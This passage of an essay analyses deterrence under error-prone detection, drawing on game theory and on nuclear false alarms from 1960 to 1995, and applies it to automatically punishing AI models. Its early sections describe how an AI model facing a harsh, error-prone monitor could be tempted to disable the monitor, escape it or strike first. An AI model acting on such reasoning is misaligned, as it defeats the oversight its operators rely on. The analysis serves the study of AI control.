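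Garoupa and Rizzolli reply that blaming the wrong person for a real crime also lets the culprit go. In their example, courts convict people, whether innocent or guilty, of other people's crimes with probability 0.1. The chance that a guilty person escapes conviction for his own crime might then rise from 0.5 to 0.6, which again lowers the limit from $25 to $20. Lando expects this effect to be small. Even if wrongful convictions numbered a tenth of all offences, and correcting them led to the real culprit 30 per cent of the time, the expected sanction would rise by only about three percentage points. He makes an exception for set-ups, where the offender may count on someone else's conviction to end the investigation. Automatic retaliation is vulnerable to such set-ups because it punishes without investigating.

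An outsider who forges evidence only when the agent complies can do more damage. With s = 0.5, the largest temptation deterred is 37.5. With s = 0.9, the agent faces a 90.5 per cent risk of punishment if it complies and 90 per cent if it violates, so breaking the rule is slightly safer. An outsider with that much control over the trigger could blackmail the agent into misbehaving.

### Why a harsher penalty is a poor remedy

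Under the condition, an easy fix would be to raise D until (1 − s)(d − f)D is back at its old level. The table shows how this affects an agent that always complies.

| Outsider's probability s | Penalty D | Largest temptation deterred | Risk for a complying agent | Its expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 85 | 5% | 5 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 42.5 | 52.5% | 52.5 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 85 | 52.5% | 105 |
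| 0.9 | 1,000 | 85 | 90.5% | 905 |

Doubling the penalty restores deterrence against an outsider who succeeds half the time, but it also doubles the harm of every error. A complying agent then expects to lose 21 times as much as before the outsider appeared. It would now give up almost 105 to disable the monitor, move out of its reach or strike first, and the condition leaves out this new temptation. An outsider who wants to hurt the agent also gains, because each forgery does twice the damage.

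Penalties for a model also cannot exceed deletion, so if s is high enough, no available penalty will restore the old level of deterrence. Reducing s or f avoids this problem and also protects innocent agents.

### Punishment when nobody has cheated

Even without an outsider to spoof the trigger, a punisher who cannot observe conduct directly must sometimes punish the innocent to keep the threat working. Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, showed this for a cartel, a group of firms that restrict output to keep prices high. Each firm could earn more by secretly producing extra. The firms cannot see each other's output, only the market price, and a low price may mean that someone cheated or that demand was weak.

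In the model, the firms agree on a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all go back to competing, which lowers everyone's profits, and after a fixed number of periods they restrict output again. A firm that overproduces earns more right away but makes such a price war more likely. The agreement holds if each firm's gain from producing slightly more exactly equals its expected loss from the added risk.

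When this balance holds, no firm ever cheats, but price wars still break out whenever demand is weak enough. Each firm can work out that the others have kept to the agreement and that weak demand caused the low price, but they fight the price war anyway. If they ignored low prices whenever they believed one another innocent, each could overproduce without being punished, and the agreement would collapse. Once a price war has started, no firm can gain by restricting its output alone.

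Green and Porter add that the most profitable cartel gives up some profit in normal times to make price wars rarer and shorter. By restricting output less, the firms reduce the temptation to cheat, so a milder threat is enough to deter it. The owner of an automatic retaliation system could likewise make compliance more rewarding and then use a less sensitive trigger or a smaller penalty.

In the model, if a threat that relies on imperfect sensors deters perfectly, every punishment is undeserved. An agent that faces the original threat and never meets a temptation above 85 will never violate, yet the trigger will still fire in 5 per cent of cases. In terms of Bayes' rule, deterrence has reduced the base rate of violations to zero. A record of only wrongful punishments is therefore equally compatible with a threat that works perfectly and one that has no effect, because the agent might have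 complied anyway.

A human who decided each case separately would be reluctant to keep punishing under these conditions. *Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) gives an example with a single potential attacker. An attack sets off the alarm three times in four, and the alarm also sounds in a quarter of the periods without an attack. The attacker's gain is a third of the harm it would suffer from retaliation. Because d − f is one half, which is greater than one third, retaliating after every alarm would deter the attacker completely. But the defender is willing to retaliate only if at least half of the alarms are real. If attacks stopped, every alarm would be false, so the defender would stop retaliating and attacks would resume. In equilibrium, the attacker strikes a quarter of the time and the defender retaliates after two-thirds of the alarms.

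In this example, an automatic system that retaliated after slightly more than two-thirds of alarms would prevent every attack. But it would also retaliate against an innocent party in about one period in six, compared with one in eight when the defender decides case by case.

### Generosity and contrition

Errors are more dangerous when both sides can retaliate, because one mistake can start a chain of punishments. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which either player gains by defecting in any one round but both do better if they cooperate throughout. The well-known strategy tit-for-tat cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. If two tit-for-tat players meet and one defects by mistake, the other defects in the next round, the first defects in reply, and they keep alternating until another error breaks the pattern. Two automatic retaliation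 systems aimed at each other could do the same if they survived the first exchange.

Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three remedies for mistaken defections. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite player who has defected by mistake accepts the other's response without retaliating. A third strategy, Pavlov, changes its choice whenever the last round gave it a low payoff. Generous tit-for-tat was highly effective against players who had not adapted to errors. When the other players had adapted, contrite tit-for-tat restored cooperation even more quickly.

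An owner can easily make an automatic system more generous by programming it to ignore some alarms at random. Ignoring a third of them multiplies both d and f by two-thirds. In the example, this lowers the largest temptation the system deters from 85 to about 57 and spares a third of the innocent agents it would have punished. If no agent is likely to face a temptation above 57, the owner gives up nothing by being generous.

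Contrition is harder, because the player must know that it made a mistake. Wu and Axelrod studied errors in carrying out a choice, which a player who meant to cooperate can recognize. A system that reacts to a false alarm is working as designed. Its strike was justified by its own rules, so it treats the other side's response as a new attack. Someone would have to discover the error before the next retaliation, and automation removes the pause that would allow this.

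### Several suspects

So far only one agent could have committed the violation. With several suspects, the defender also has to work out who did it. Baliga and colleagues model this with several potential attackers and one defender, who sees a signal that may reveal an attack and point to a culprit. The signal can be a false alarm, miss an attack, or point to the wrong attacker.

After a signal, the defender uses Bayes' rule to divide suspicion among the attackers. Let aᵢ be the probability that attacker i strikes, qᵢ the probability that a strike by i would produce this signal, and F the probability that the signal arises without any attack. Then

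probability that i is guilty = aᵢqᵢ / (a₁q₁ + a₂q₂ + … + F)

The defender retaliates only if a suspect is likely enough to be guilty that the benefit of hitting a guilty party outweighs the risk of hitting an innocent one. Each attacker applies a version of the compliance condition, striking if its gain exceeds the added risk of retaliation.

If one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others are then less likely to face retaliation for their own attacks, so they also attack more often. A defender who blames everything on a notorious enemy therefore makes it safer for quieter ones to attack. The same would hold for a company that runs several AI models on shared servers and suspects only the least trusted one.

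Better detection can make this worse. In one example, Iran faces possible cyberattacks from Israel and Saudi Arabia and retaliates only when it is at least 75 per cent sure of the culprit. At first, Israel attacks at 80 per cent of its opportunities and Saudi Arabia at 50 per cent, and Iran misses a third of the attacks by each country. All the detected Israeli attacks look Israeli, while half of the detected Saudi attacks look Saudi and half look Israeli. Iran can be certain about an attack that looks Saudi and about 76 per cent sure of one that looks Israeli, so it retaliates in both cases.

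Iran then learns to detect the Israeli attacks it used to miss, but these look Saudi. At the old rates of attack, only about 38 per cent of the attacks that look Saudi really are, so Iran stops retaliating against Saudi Arabia. Saudi Arabia responds by attacking at every opportunity. More of the attacks that look Israeli are now Saudi, so Iran becomes less sure who is behind them and stops retaliating for those too. Israel and Saudi Arabia then both attack whenever they can, although Iran misses fewer attacks than before.

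An automatic system that always struck the country named by the signal would leave each attacker's own risk of retaliation unchanged, so both would attack as often as before. But the system would now hit Saudi Arabia after a third of Israel's attacks. Automation preserves deterrence in this case because the system retaliates even when doubt would stop a careful human.

In the model, deterrence always improves when the defender has fewer false alarms or detects more attacks whose perpetrators it can reliably identify. It even improves when the defender misses an attack that it would otherwise have blamed on the wrong country. If the chance of detecting an attack is independent of how well the defender identifies the attacker, suspicion depends only on the ratio of detections to false alarms, as it did for a single agent in Bayes' rule.

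More certainty about who attacked can also weaken deterrence. Suppose the United States finds a snippet of code that only North Korean hackers use. An attack containing it is certainly North Korean, but an attack without it now looks more like a false alarm, so the United States becomes less willing to respond. When Baliga and colleagues add such a clue to their single-attacker example, the rate of attack rises from a quarter to a third. This happens only because the defender chooses its response after seeing the evidence. A defender who had fixed the response in advance could keep treating both kinds of evidence as before.

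An extension of the model covers false flags, in which one attacker imitates another. The imitator prefers to copy a rival that is aggressive, easy to imitate, and easy to detect and identify, because a signal that points to such a rival leaves little suspicion for anyone else. Better attribution of one suspect's attacks can therefore make that suspect more attractive to imitate. American officials say that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it hacked the 2018 Winter Olympics. The imitator in the model gains from its own attack and wants only to avoid blame. A spoofer who wants to see the rival punished gains from the retaliation itself, so it has a stronger motive than the imitator in the model.

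Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit to a policy in advance should retaliate more often after some signals, and that every attacker then strikes less. But the defender may do best to retaliate less often after weak evidence. In one example, a defender who can't commit retaliates half the time, whether the signal is weak or strong. A defender who can commit ignores the weak signal and retaliates three-quarters of the time after the strong one. Because this policy deters more attacks, a larger share of the weak signals are false alarms. This supports automating retaliation only for the clearest evidence.

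In the model, adding a more destructive weapon to the defender's arsenal always strengthens deterrence, but the defender still chooses a weapon case by case and uses the heavier one only when the evidence justifies it. An automatic system with a single heavy penalty would apply it to every alarm. The model also leaves out counter-retaliation, which would make each mistake more damaging in a conflict between armed states.

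### The threat that leaves something to chance

The economist Thomas Schelling gave what is probably the best reason to tolerate some risk of misfire. Few people would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over a minor offence, but a threat to do something that might lead to one is more credible. Schelling (1980) covers threats with a random element in two chapters of *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, the second of which is titled "The Threat That Leaves Something to Chance".

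*Randomization of threats and promises* (Schelling, 1959) starts from games of pure conflict, where players randomise so that an opponent cannot predict their moves. Randomising a threat can also reduce the expected size of an enormous punishment. Suppose the penalty is 10,000 instead of 100, with d and f unchanged. Carrying it out after only 1 per cent of alarms is enough to deter a temptation of 85. The threatener also faces only a small risk of disaster, so it may be willing to carry out the threat.

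Moving troops or putting missiles on alert in a crisis raises the risk that events will get out of control, and the opponent can lower that risk by backing down. An essay in War Room, a journal of the US Army War College, recommends raising the risk in this way to deter a Chinese attack on Taiwan, as an answer to doubts about American resolve. By the same logic, a retaliation system known to be fallible might frighten an opponent into ending a crisis sooner.

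Only risk that depends on the opponent's conduct can deter the opponent. Suppose that an automatic system has a 0.1 per cent chance of firing by mistake on each day it is on. If its owner turns it on at the start of a crisis and off when the opponent yields, a ten-day crisis carries a risk of about 1 per cent, which the opponent can reduce by yielding sooner. If the system is always on, the risk over a year is about 31 per cent, however well the opponent behaves. This constant risk adds nothing to deterrence, and it weakens deterrence if the punishment can happen only once. It also gives the opponent a reason to attack the system.

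Schelling's argument can therefore support a system that nobody can stop once the trigger has been met, as long as its owner can switch it off before then. Perimeter, which officials were to switch on only in a crisis, would roughly fit if it had not been secret. The argument does not support a machine that its owner can never switch off. The threat to activate such a machine might deter an opponent, but once it is on, yielding no longer makes anyone safer.

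The argument is weaker still if an outsider can forge the trigger, because the opponent cannot remove that risk by yielding. In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, Schelling listed false alarms and attacks inspired by mischief among the dangers that nuclear forces had to withstand. He called for forces that could respond with "care, control, and sensitivity".

Most punishments of an AI model would do its operators too little harm for them to need Schelling's argument for leaving a threat partly to chance. Leaving it to chance is useful only when the punishment would badly hurt the operators themselves, and carrying it out by mistake would hurt them just as badly.

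## Nuclear false alarms, 1960 to 1995

Nuclear early-warning systems have reported attacks that were not happening, and some of these reports led crews to start bomber engines or launch fighters. No country has ever retaliated because of a false warning, so these cases record how people responded to one. We can also use them to test automatic retaliation by checking whether each false alarm met a given trigger condition. One trigger might fire on the first indication of an attack, another only when two physically different sensors agree, and a third only after nuclear weapons have exploded.

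*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two American senators, describes the system that produced the best-documented false alarms. Infrared satellites detected the flame of a missile's motor, and ground radars later tracked the missile. The data went to NORAD, which sent its analysis to the Strategic Air Command (SAC), then in charge of American bombers and land-based missiles, and to command posts in the Pentagon and Maryland.

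When a signal looks doubtful, duty officers at these posts hold a missile display conference. If NORAD's commander thinks a threat is possible, a threat assessment conference brings in more senior people and starts measures to protect the forces. A missile attack conference would add the president, but by the time of the report nobody had convened one.

### Moonrise and silence

In October 1960 a new warning radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the rising moon, and the system mistook them for missiles and reported an attack. According to the National Security Archive, officers quickly recognized the report as false. No second kind of sensor could check the radar's report, because the United States did not put its infrared warning satellites into orbit until the 1970s.

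On 24 November 1961, SAC's headquarters lost contact with the Greenland radar and with NORAD at the same time. A Soviet strike on the warning system would have had the same effect, so SAC had its bomber crews start their engines. The crew of a bomber flying near the radar site then reported no attack. The lines were supposed to be independent, but they all ran through one relay station in Colorado, where a motor had overheated.

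A dead-man trigger would also have treated the silence as a sign of attack. A fault in one motor had cut both lines, though losing them at once looked like confirmation. A positive report from the bomber settled the matter, but a machine that only monitored for missing signals would not have checked for such a report.

### The exercise of 9 November 1979

Shortly before nine in the morning on 9 November 1979, screens at NORAD, SAC and the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack, with 1,400 missiles according to documents that the National Security Archive published in 2020. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses how realistic the attack looked. The screens showed a strike on command centres, bombers and land-based missiles, exactly the attack American officers had practised for.

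The forces reacted at once. At least ten fighters took off, bomber crews went to their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. Forden also reports, in *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age*, that the underground launch centres for Minuteman missiles received a preliminary warning. Meanwhile, officers checked the raw satellite data and contacted the radar sites, and found no sign of missiles from either.

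According to the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979*, the false data was on the live system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to become confident that no attack was under way. The Union of Concerned Scientists gives six minutes instead of eight. American officials at the time estimated that a president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation, so either delay could have used up most or all of that time. NORAD officers later told Senator Hart that they had seen "a very high probability" of a false warning almost from the start, but aircraft still took off.

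NORAD was using software that simulated an attack to test its computers, and the simulated data somehow passed into the regular warning display. Press reports instead blamed a technician who had loaded a training tape into the wrong computer. Wright and Forden repeat this version, which the National Security Archive calls a distortion. NORAD's commander acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the precise failure, and four months later he was still unsure whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. Engineers can't show that they have fixed a fault they can't reproduce. NORAD had earlier asked for a separate computer for testing, but the request was refused for lack of funds.

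*Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes similar accidents in the Soviet Union. In January 1978, the commander of a radar site in the Far East was showing his equipment to a senior party official. He ran the combat computer in training mode without telling his superiors, and a simulated Chinese missile attack reached every higher command centre, including the General Staff. The command centre of the early-warning army cancelled the alarm about seven minutes before the simulated missiles were due to land. In March 1979, a computer treated an American missile path stored for calibration as a real one.

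### The faulty chip of June 1980

At about 2:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC) showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later the number rose. It reached 200, according to what appears to be a memo from Secretary of Defense Harold Brown, published by the National Security Archive. SAC telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. Less than two minutes after the first display, the SAC controller nevertheless ordered the bomber crews to start their engines, as his instructions required on any indication of an attack.

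The display then cleared, and the crews shut down their engines but stayed on board. Six minutes after the first false reading, SAC's screen showed 2,020 land-based missiles. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's screen showed 200 submarine-launched missiles. Soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles appeared, all of which had supposedly landed already.

Hart and Goldwater report that every command post concluded within minutes that the data were wrong, because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not develop as they would in a real attack, and different command posts were seeing different numbers. The Pentagon's duty officer still convened a threat assessment conference, which the senators explain as a way to close the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But such a conference also sets off protective measures. The Pacific Command's airborne command post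 took off after NORAD had confirmed that there was no attack. About half an hour passed between the first false reading and the end of the alert.

NORAD then ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault. The fault recurred on the afternoon of 6 June, and SAC again sent its crews to start their engines. The White House memo *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), written that day, described the information as almost identical to that of 3 June. NORAD reported within minutes that there was no threat, but false launches kept appearing while the engineers searched for the source.

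Investigators traced both alarms to a faulty 46-cent chip. NORAD constantly sent test messages to the other command posts to check that its lines to them were working. These messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. The chip replaced some of the zeros with 2s at random, which explains why the screens showed 2, 200, 220 and 2,020. NORAD had no display of its outgoing messages, so its own officers could not see the false warnings they were sending.

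The satellites, the radars and NORAD's analysis had all worked correctly, but the equipment that put the results into messages had introduced an error. An automatic system that took its orders from those messages would have retaliated even though every sensor correctly showed no attack. NORAD later changed the format of the test message and added a display of outgoing data. New instructions required SAC's duty officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data directly from the sensors before alerting the crews.

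Even in this case, some doubt remained about the cause. Brown wrote to President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspected chip to fail again in tests, and Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence. This is hard to reconcile with the senators' account that NORAD reproduced the fault on 6 June, unless later attempts failed.

### The night of the telephone call

The best-known story about these alarms comes from the memoirs of Robert Gates, a future secretary of defense who had served on the staff of Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. At three in the morning, Brzezinski's military assistant, William Odom, called him to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski asked for confirmation, and Odom called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced that the United States had to retaliate. One minute before Brzezinski meant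 to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches.

The National Security Archive's 2012 account dated Brzezinski's call to 9 November 1979, which agrees with Gates's explanation that someone had put exercise tapes into the computer. The Archive's 2020 posting quotes Odom on the conference call of 3 June 1980: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie". *Nuclear False Warnings and the Risk of Catastrophe* (Kimball, 2019) was revised after these documents appeared and moves Brzezinski's call to 3 June, but it still attributes the alarm to the simulation software that caused the November one.

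The details of Gates's account fit the June alarm better than the November one. The June alarm began at night, at 2:26 a.m. in Washington, while the November alarm began in the morning. Gates's figures of 250 and 2,200 are also closer to the 200 and 2,020 on the June displays than to the 1,400 of November. If he was describing June, the exercise tape must be a detail mistakenly included from the November incident.

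A third incident may have added to the confusion. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* describes a false report of a single missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. This was evidently the alarm of 3 October 1979, which Hart and Goldwater trace to a radar that picked up a falling rocket body. Odom told Brzezinski that the experience made him wonder how to use the remaining four or five minutes.

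If the call did come on 3 June, the man who would wake the president was still hearing that thousands of missiles were coming after the command posts had concluded, within minutes, that the data were wrong. That delay is worrying, and the story usually leaves it out. However, Gates told the story second-hand and many years later, so the exact timing is not very reliable.

### Sunlight on clouds, 26 September 1983

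The Soviet alarm of 1983 came at a worse time. In a 1981 speech published by the National Security Archive (2018), Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, had told his officers that their main objective was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike. By 1983 he led the country. On 1 September that year, Soviet ground controllers mistook an off-course Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance aircraft, so a Soviet fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

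The Soviet Union had just begun to use a set of warning satellites called Oko ("eye"). They watched the edge of the Earth instead of looking straight down at the American missile fields. Forden explains that this angle was meant to make a rising missile stand out against black space, and to let the thick layer of air along the line of sight dim any sunlight reflected from clouds and snow.

Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstruct how this arrangement probably failed. Shortly after midnight, Moscow time, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near the top of its orbit, about 32,000 kilometres up. Seen from the satellite, the sun would have been directly behind Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, an alignment that occurs only near the equinox. High clouds over the base could then reflect sunlight into the infrared sensor, because they were above most of the air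 that was meant to absorb it. As different clouds lit up, the computer reported one launch, then another, and eventually five.

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the satellite control centre south of Moscow that night. His crew checked the equipment and the software and found nothing wrong. The operators could also inspect a picture from the satellite, but according to Podvig it did not confirm a launch. Petrov told the command centre above him that the alarm was false. No account describes Soviet forces going on alert.

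He gave several reasons. He thought a surprise attack was unlikely even in a tense year, and he expected a real one to be massive. "When people start a war, they don't start it with only five missiles," he said later. He was familiar with false alarms, and the new system was unproven. According to Chatham House, the British policy institute, the computer had given its warning the highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious because he did not think the system could be that reliable in such conditions. He had been debugging the main computer for several weeks. Even so, he put the odds that the attack was real at 50/50.

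Those odds give little reassurance to anyone who wants a person in the chain. Petrov had no decisive evidence when he reported the alarm as false, and he had to wait to find out whether he was right. Soviet radars could detect a warhead only about 15 minutes before it landed, roughly halfway through its flight, so the lack of a radar detection in the first minutes did not show that the alarm was false.

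In Podvig's account, the computer seems to have sent the alarm up the chain of command automatically, as far as the General Staff, before Petrov corrected it with his own assessment. This contradicts a popular version of the story, which Kimball and Forden both give, in which Petrov refused to pass the alarm to his superiors. A commission later found that the software had misread the signal in difficult lighting. The next year the Soviet Union apparently began using a satellite over the Atlantic, which viewed the missile fields from another angle. Petrov believed the investigators had wanted to blame him for the faults of a system that had been rushed into service.

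### The Norwegian rocket, 25 January 1995

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket from the Norwegian island of Andøya to study the northern lights. It rose towards the North Pole, to a height of about 1,500 kilometres, and a Russian radar on the Kola peninsula detected it. The rocket was much larger than any launched from the site before, and its path looked to the radar crew like that of a Trident missile fired from an American submarine. A single Trident missile exploding high above the atmosphere could have blinded Russia's radars before a larger attack.

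Norway had announced the launch in advance, but Podvig thinks the alarm most likely occurred because the notice never reached the radar operators. Russian observers established within minutes that the rocket was flying away from Russia. Later that day the news agency Interfax reported that missile defences had shot the rocket down. Russia had no such defences in the region, and the agency withdrew the story about an hour later.

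The incident became famous because of a statement President Boris Yeltsin made the next day. He said he had used his "black suitcase" for the first time, to contact the defence minister and the generals, and that together they had tracked the rocket from beginning to end. The briefcase, called Cheget, connects the president to his military commanders and lets them authorise the first step towards a nuclear launch.

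Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects conflicting accounts of how far the alert spread. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian diplomat, wrote that the system activated itself up to the briefcase, but that the alert reportedly never reached the launch crews. David Hoffman of the Washington Post described a heightened alert throughout Russia's strategic forces.

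Podvig doubts that the briefcase played any part that day. No disinterested source who knows the system has confirmed that it was switched on, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated it to Yeltsin a day later. They had reasons to stage the demonstration. The war in Chechnya was going badly, and at the time the newspaper Kommersant suggested that the president wanted to remind the West of Russia's nuclear weapons. The officers who ran the warning system were also trying to stop another branch of the armed forces from taking it over.

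### How near these alarms came to war

Podvig's main reason for thinking that the danger has been exaggerated is the procedure that stood between an alarm and a launch. Soviet planners expected to absorb an attack and then retaliate with whatever had survived. He reconstructs the sequence as follows:

1. An alarm passed from the satellite centre to the command post of the early-warning army, then to that of the Air Defence Forces, and then to the General Staff.
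2. The duty officer at the General Staff set up a conference call, probably with the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. If they agreed, they sent a preliminary command. In peacetime the forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command made it possible to transmit one.
4. The General Staff waited for confirmation, normally in the form of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
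5. The leaders then decided whether to order a launch.

On this account, the 1983 alarm completed only the first step. If Petrov had confirmed the attack and everyone above him had believed it, the most they would have done under the procedure was send the preliminary command. The same applies to Yeltsin in 1995, with or without his briefcase. Podvig also told Russia Matters that the Russian system is not designed to launch anything in response to a single missile.

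Pavel Podvig has become less alarmed about the 1983 incident. In a 2000 article, he, Forden and Postol described it as "all but disastrous", but in his 2025 paper he finds a catastrophic outcome extremely unlikely.

Others disagree sharply. Peter Pry, a former CIA official, called the 1995 alarm "the single most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age", because no leader had previously opened a nuclear briefcase in response to a threat he believed was real. Joseph Cirincione, an arms-control analyst, wrote that a global nuclear war almost started by mistake and that Yeltsin's officers are believed to have told him he had to launch. Chatham House holds that the 1983 alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war.

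Podvig has the better case on 1995. Pry's ranking depends on the briefcase, which is the most doubtful part of the story, and Cirincione qualified his account of the generals' advice with "we believe". The warning system had detected one rocket, in a year of good relations with the West. Forden also calls the moment dangerous, but points out that Russia's satellites still monitored the American missile fields around the clock and would have shown Yeltsin that no massive attack was coming.

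The 1983 case is harder to settle, partly because, as Podvig concedes, there are hardly any documents on Soviet accidents. His account relies on memoirs, semi-official histories and interviews. Procedures also show what planners intended, but leaders who already feared an American first strike might not have followed them. Launching on warning was technically possible. Forden imagines the same sunlight producing reports of hundreds of launches instead of five, which would have removed Petrov's best reason to doubt the warning. However, Chatham House accepts that Soviet forces were not meant to launch on warning, which is hard to reconcile with "very easily". War in 1983 was unlikely because several people would have had to make the same mistake in turn and then break their own rules, but the surviving evidence isn't enough to estimate how unlikely.

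The reassurance also applies only to a country that waits before retaliating. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has listed reliable data on a missile launch among the conditions for using nuclear weapons, and the 2024 version added massive attacks by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks that Russia's procedure may not have changed, but that an actual move to launch on warning would make every false alarm more dangerous.

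American plans to launch under attack date from the late 1970s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who studied nuclear command, argued that these plans weakened an older safeguard, confirming that an attack was in progress or had already occurred. If he was right, the American alarms of 1979 and 1980 may have been more dangerous than the Russian alarm that Pry ranked first.

### Human safeguards

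After the false alarms of June 1980, Harold Brown warned Carter that another, unrelated malfunction might produce a false alert at any time, so the country had to rely on the people who read the data. In his memo, quoted in Time, he wrote that with these "human safeguards" there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on ambiguous computer information. Hart and Goldwater agreed. They thought that the United States had in no way been close to nuclear war, and that the system as a whole had worked because people had correctly recognized the machines' errors.

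The record gives Brown a good deal of support. In every case from 1960 to 1995, people recognised the error before anyone did anything irreversible. In a lesser-known incident in the mid-1970s, Podvig reports, a malfunction sent about thirty Soviet missile command centres an automatic order to go on combat alert. Staff at all but one recognised the order as a mistake and ignored it. If machines built to obey had run the centres, all of them would have gone on alert.

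Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, saw the alarms as symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, according to the National Security Archive's summary of his book *The Limits of Safety*. He criticised officials for blaming a cheap chip or a careless technician. In his view, such accidents are normal in complex systems, and organisations are bad at learning from them because they have persuaded themselves that the system is foolproof. He also argued that if one of the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or come during a crisis, nervous officers might have launched the bombers.

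Several facts from these months fit his account:

- In March 1980, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that stringent safeguards would prevent a repetition of the November alarm. The next false alarms came less than three months later.
- Before June 1980, nobody kept records of how often NORAD's computers and communications equipment sent false data.
- On 6 June, SAC started its bombers' engines on numbers like those that had fooled it three days earlier, while NORAD was deliberately trying to reproduce the fault.
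- The State Department told the NATO allies that an earlier alert had caused the fighters to take off in November 1979. Sagan found that no such alert had occurred.

Brown's assurance does not cover how the Soviet Union might react to a false alarm. Five days after the November alarm, Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". Washington replied that his message was inaccurate and unacceptable. Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet affairs, objected to the reply's tone. He noted that such false alerts were not rare and said the complacency about them disturbed him. Crews can shut down engines and recall command aircraft, but an opponent may already have seen the alert. When journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might respond to an American alert with one of their own, an official could say only that he hoped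 they had the same safeguards.

Brown and Sagan were partly answering different questions. Brown asked whether people had caught the errors, which they had, while Sagan asked whether the organisation could be trusted to keep catching them. A short list of successes isn't enough to establish that. Sagan's argument also applies to automation, since the organisation that failed to isolate its test software would also build and maintain the automatic trigger.

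Better sensors make false alarms rarer, but they also make human judgement harder to rely on, because the people on duty have less reason to doubt a false alarm when one occurs. Podvig lists the poor reliability of Soviet warning systems among the things that kept the country safe, since operators used to frequent malfunctions expected the next alarm to be another. Petrov trusted his judgement over the computer partly because the computer was new.

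### What an automatic trigger would have done

The table applies the three triggers to these incidents, one of which began with real missiles. On 15 March 1980, a Soviet submarine force fired four missiles from near the Kuril Islands during training, and the projected path of one was unusual enough that the Americans convened a threat assessment conference.

| Incident | First indication | Two kinds of sensor | Nuclear detonations |
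|---|---|---|---|
| Moon echo, 1960 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Lost communications, 1961 | Fires if silence counts as an indication | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Exercise data, November 1979 | Fires | Depends on where it gets its data | Does not fire if it measures real explosions |
| Soviet missile training, March 1980 | Fires | Could fire | Does not fire |
| Faulty chip, June 1980 | Fires | Depends on where it gets its data | Does not fire if it measures real explosions |
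| Sunlight on clouds, 1983 | Fires | Does not fire | Does not fire |
| Norwegian rocket, 1995 | Fires | Could fire with wider satellite coverage | Does not fire |

A trigger that fired on the first indication of attack would have started a nuclear war in each of these years, except possibly 1961. SAC's standing order to start bomber engines on any indication was in effect such a trigger, and false alarms set it off twice in four days. Hart and Goldwater reasonably defended the order as prudent, because bombers have only minutes to escape and crews can switch their engines off again.

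Requiring a minimum number of missiles would have helped less than Petrov's reasoning suggests. A threshold of ten would have screened out the alarms of March 1980 (four missiles), 1983 (five) and 1995 (one rocket). It would not have stopped those of November 1979 and June 1980, when screens showed hundreds or thousands of missiles. A software fault can report any number of missiles, and exercises are designed to look like the attack that planners most fear.

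The two-sensor rule does better, and it is close to how American officers caught the errors of November 1979 and June 1980, when they compared the warnings with raw data from satellites and radars. But it works only if the trigger also takes its data directly from the sensors. In 1979 the false attack was already inside NORAD's computers. A realistic simulation would probably include both satellite and radar reports, so a trigger connected to the computers' output could have found two sensors in agreement. In 1980 the fault occurred at a later stage, in the outgoing messages.

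The rule has another limit that better wiring does not remove, because two sensors can show that a missile is flying but not why it was launched. In March 1980 the missiles were real, and a satellite and a radar could both have detected them accurately. The same would have been true of the Norwegian rocket if a Russian satellite had been covering that stretch of sea. Distinguishing these launches from an attack required information that no sensor measures, such as a training schedule or a letter from the Norwegian authorities.

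Detonation is the only one of the three conditions that none of these events would have met, provided the trigger detected explosions by measuring light, shock waves and radiation. On 3 June 1980 a display wrongly showed that 220 missiles had already landed, so a trigger that counted calculated impacts as explosions would have fired.

A country can wait for detonations before retaliating only if enough of its forces would survive them. Podvig cites a Soviet document based on the assumption that only about 15 per cent of mobile missile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Wright calculated in 2015 that if the United States lost all 450 of its land-based missiles, it would still have about 1,050 warheads on submarines. He concluded that the option of launching early did not add enough to deterrence to justify the risk of a mistake.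 Kimball likewise wants nuclear-armed states to rule out using their weapons until they have confirmed a nuclear explosion on their own soil.

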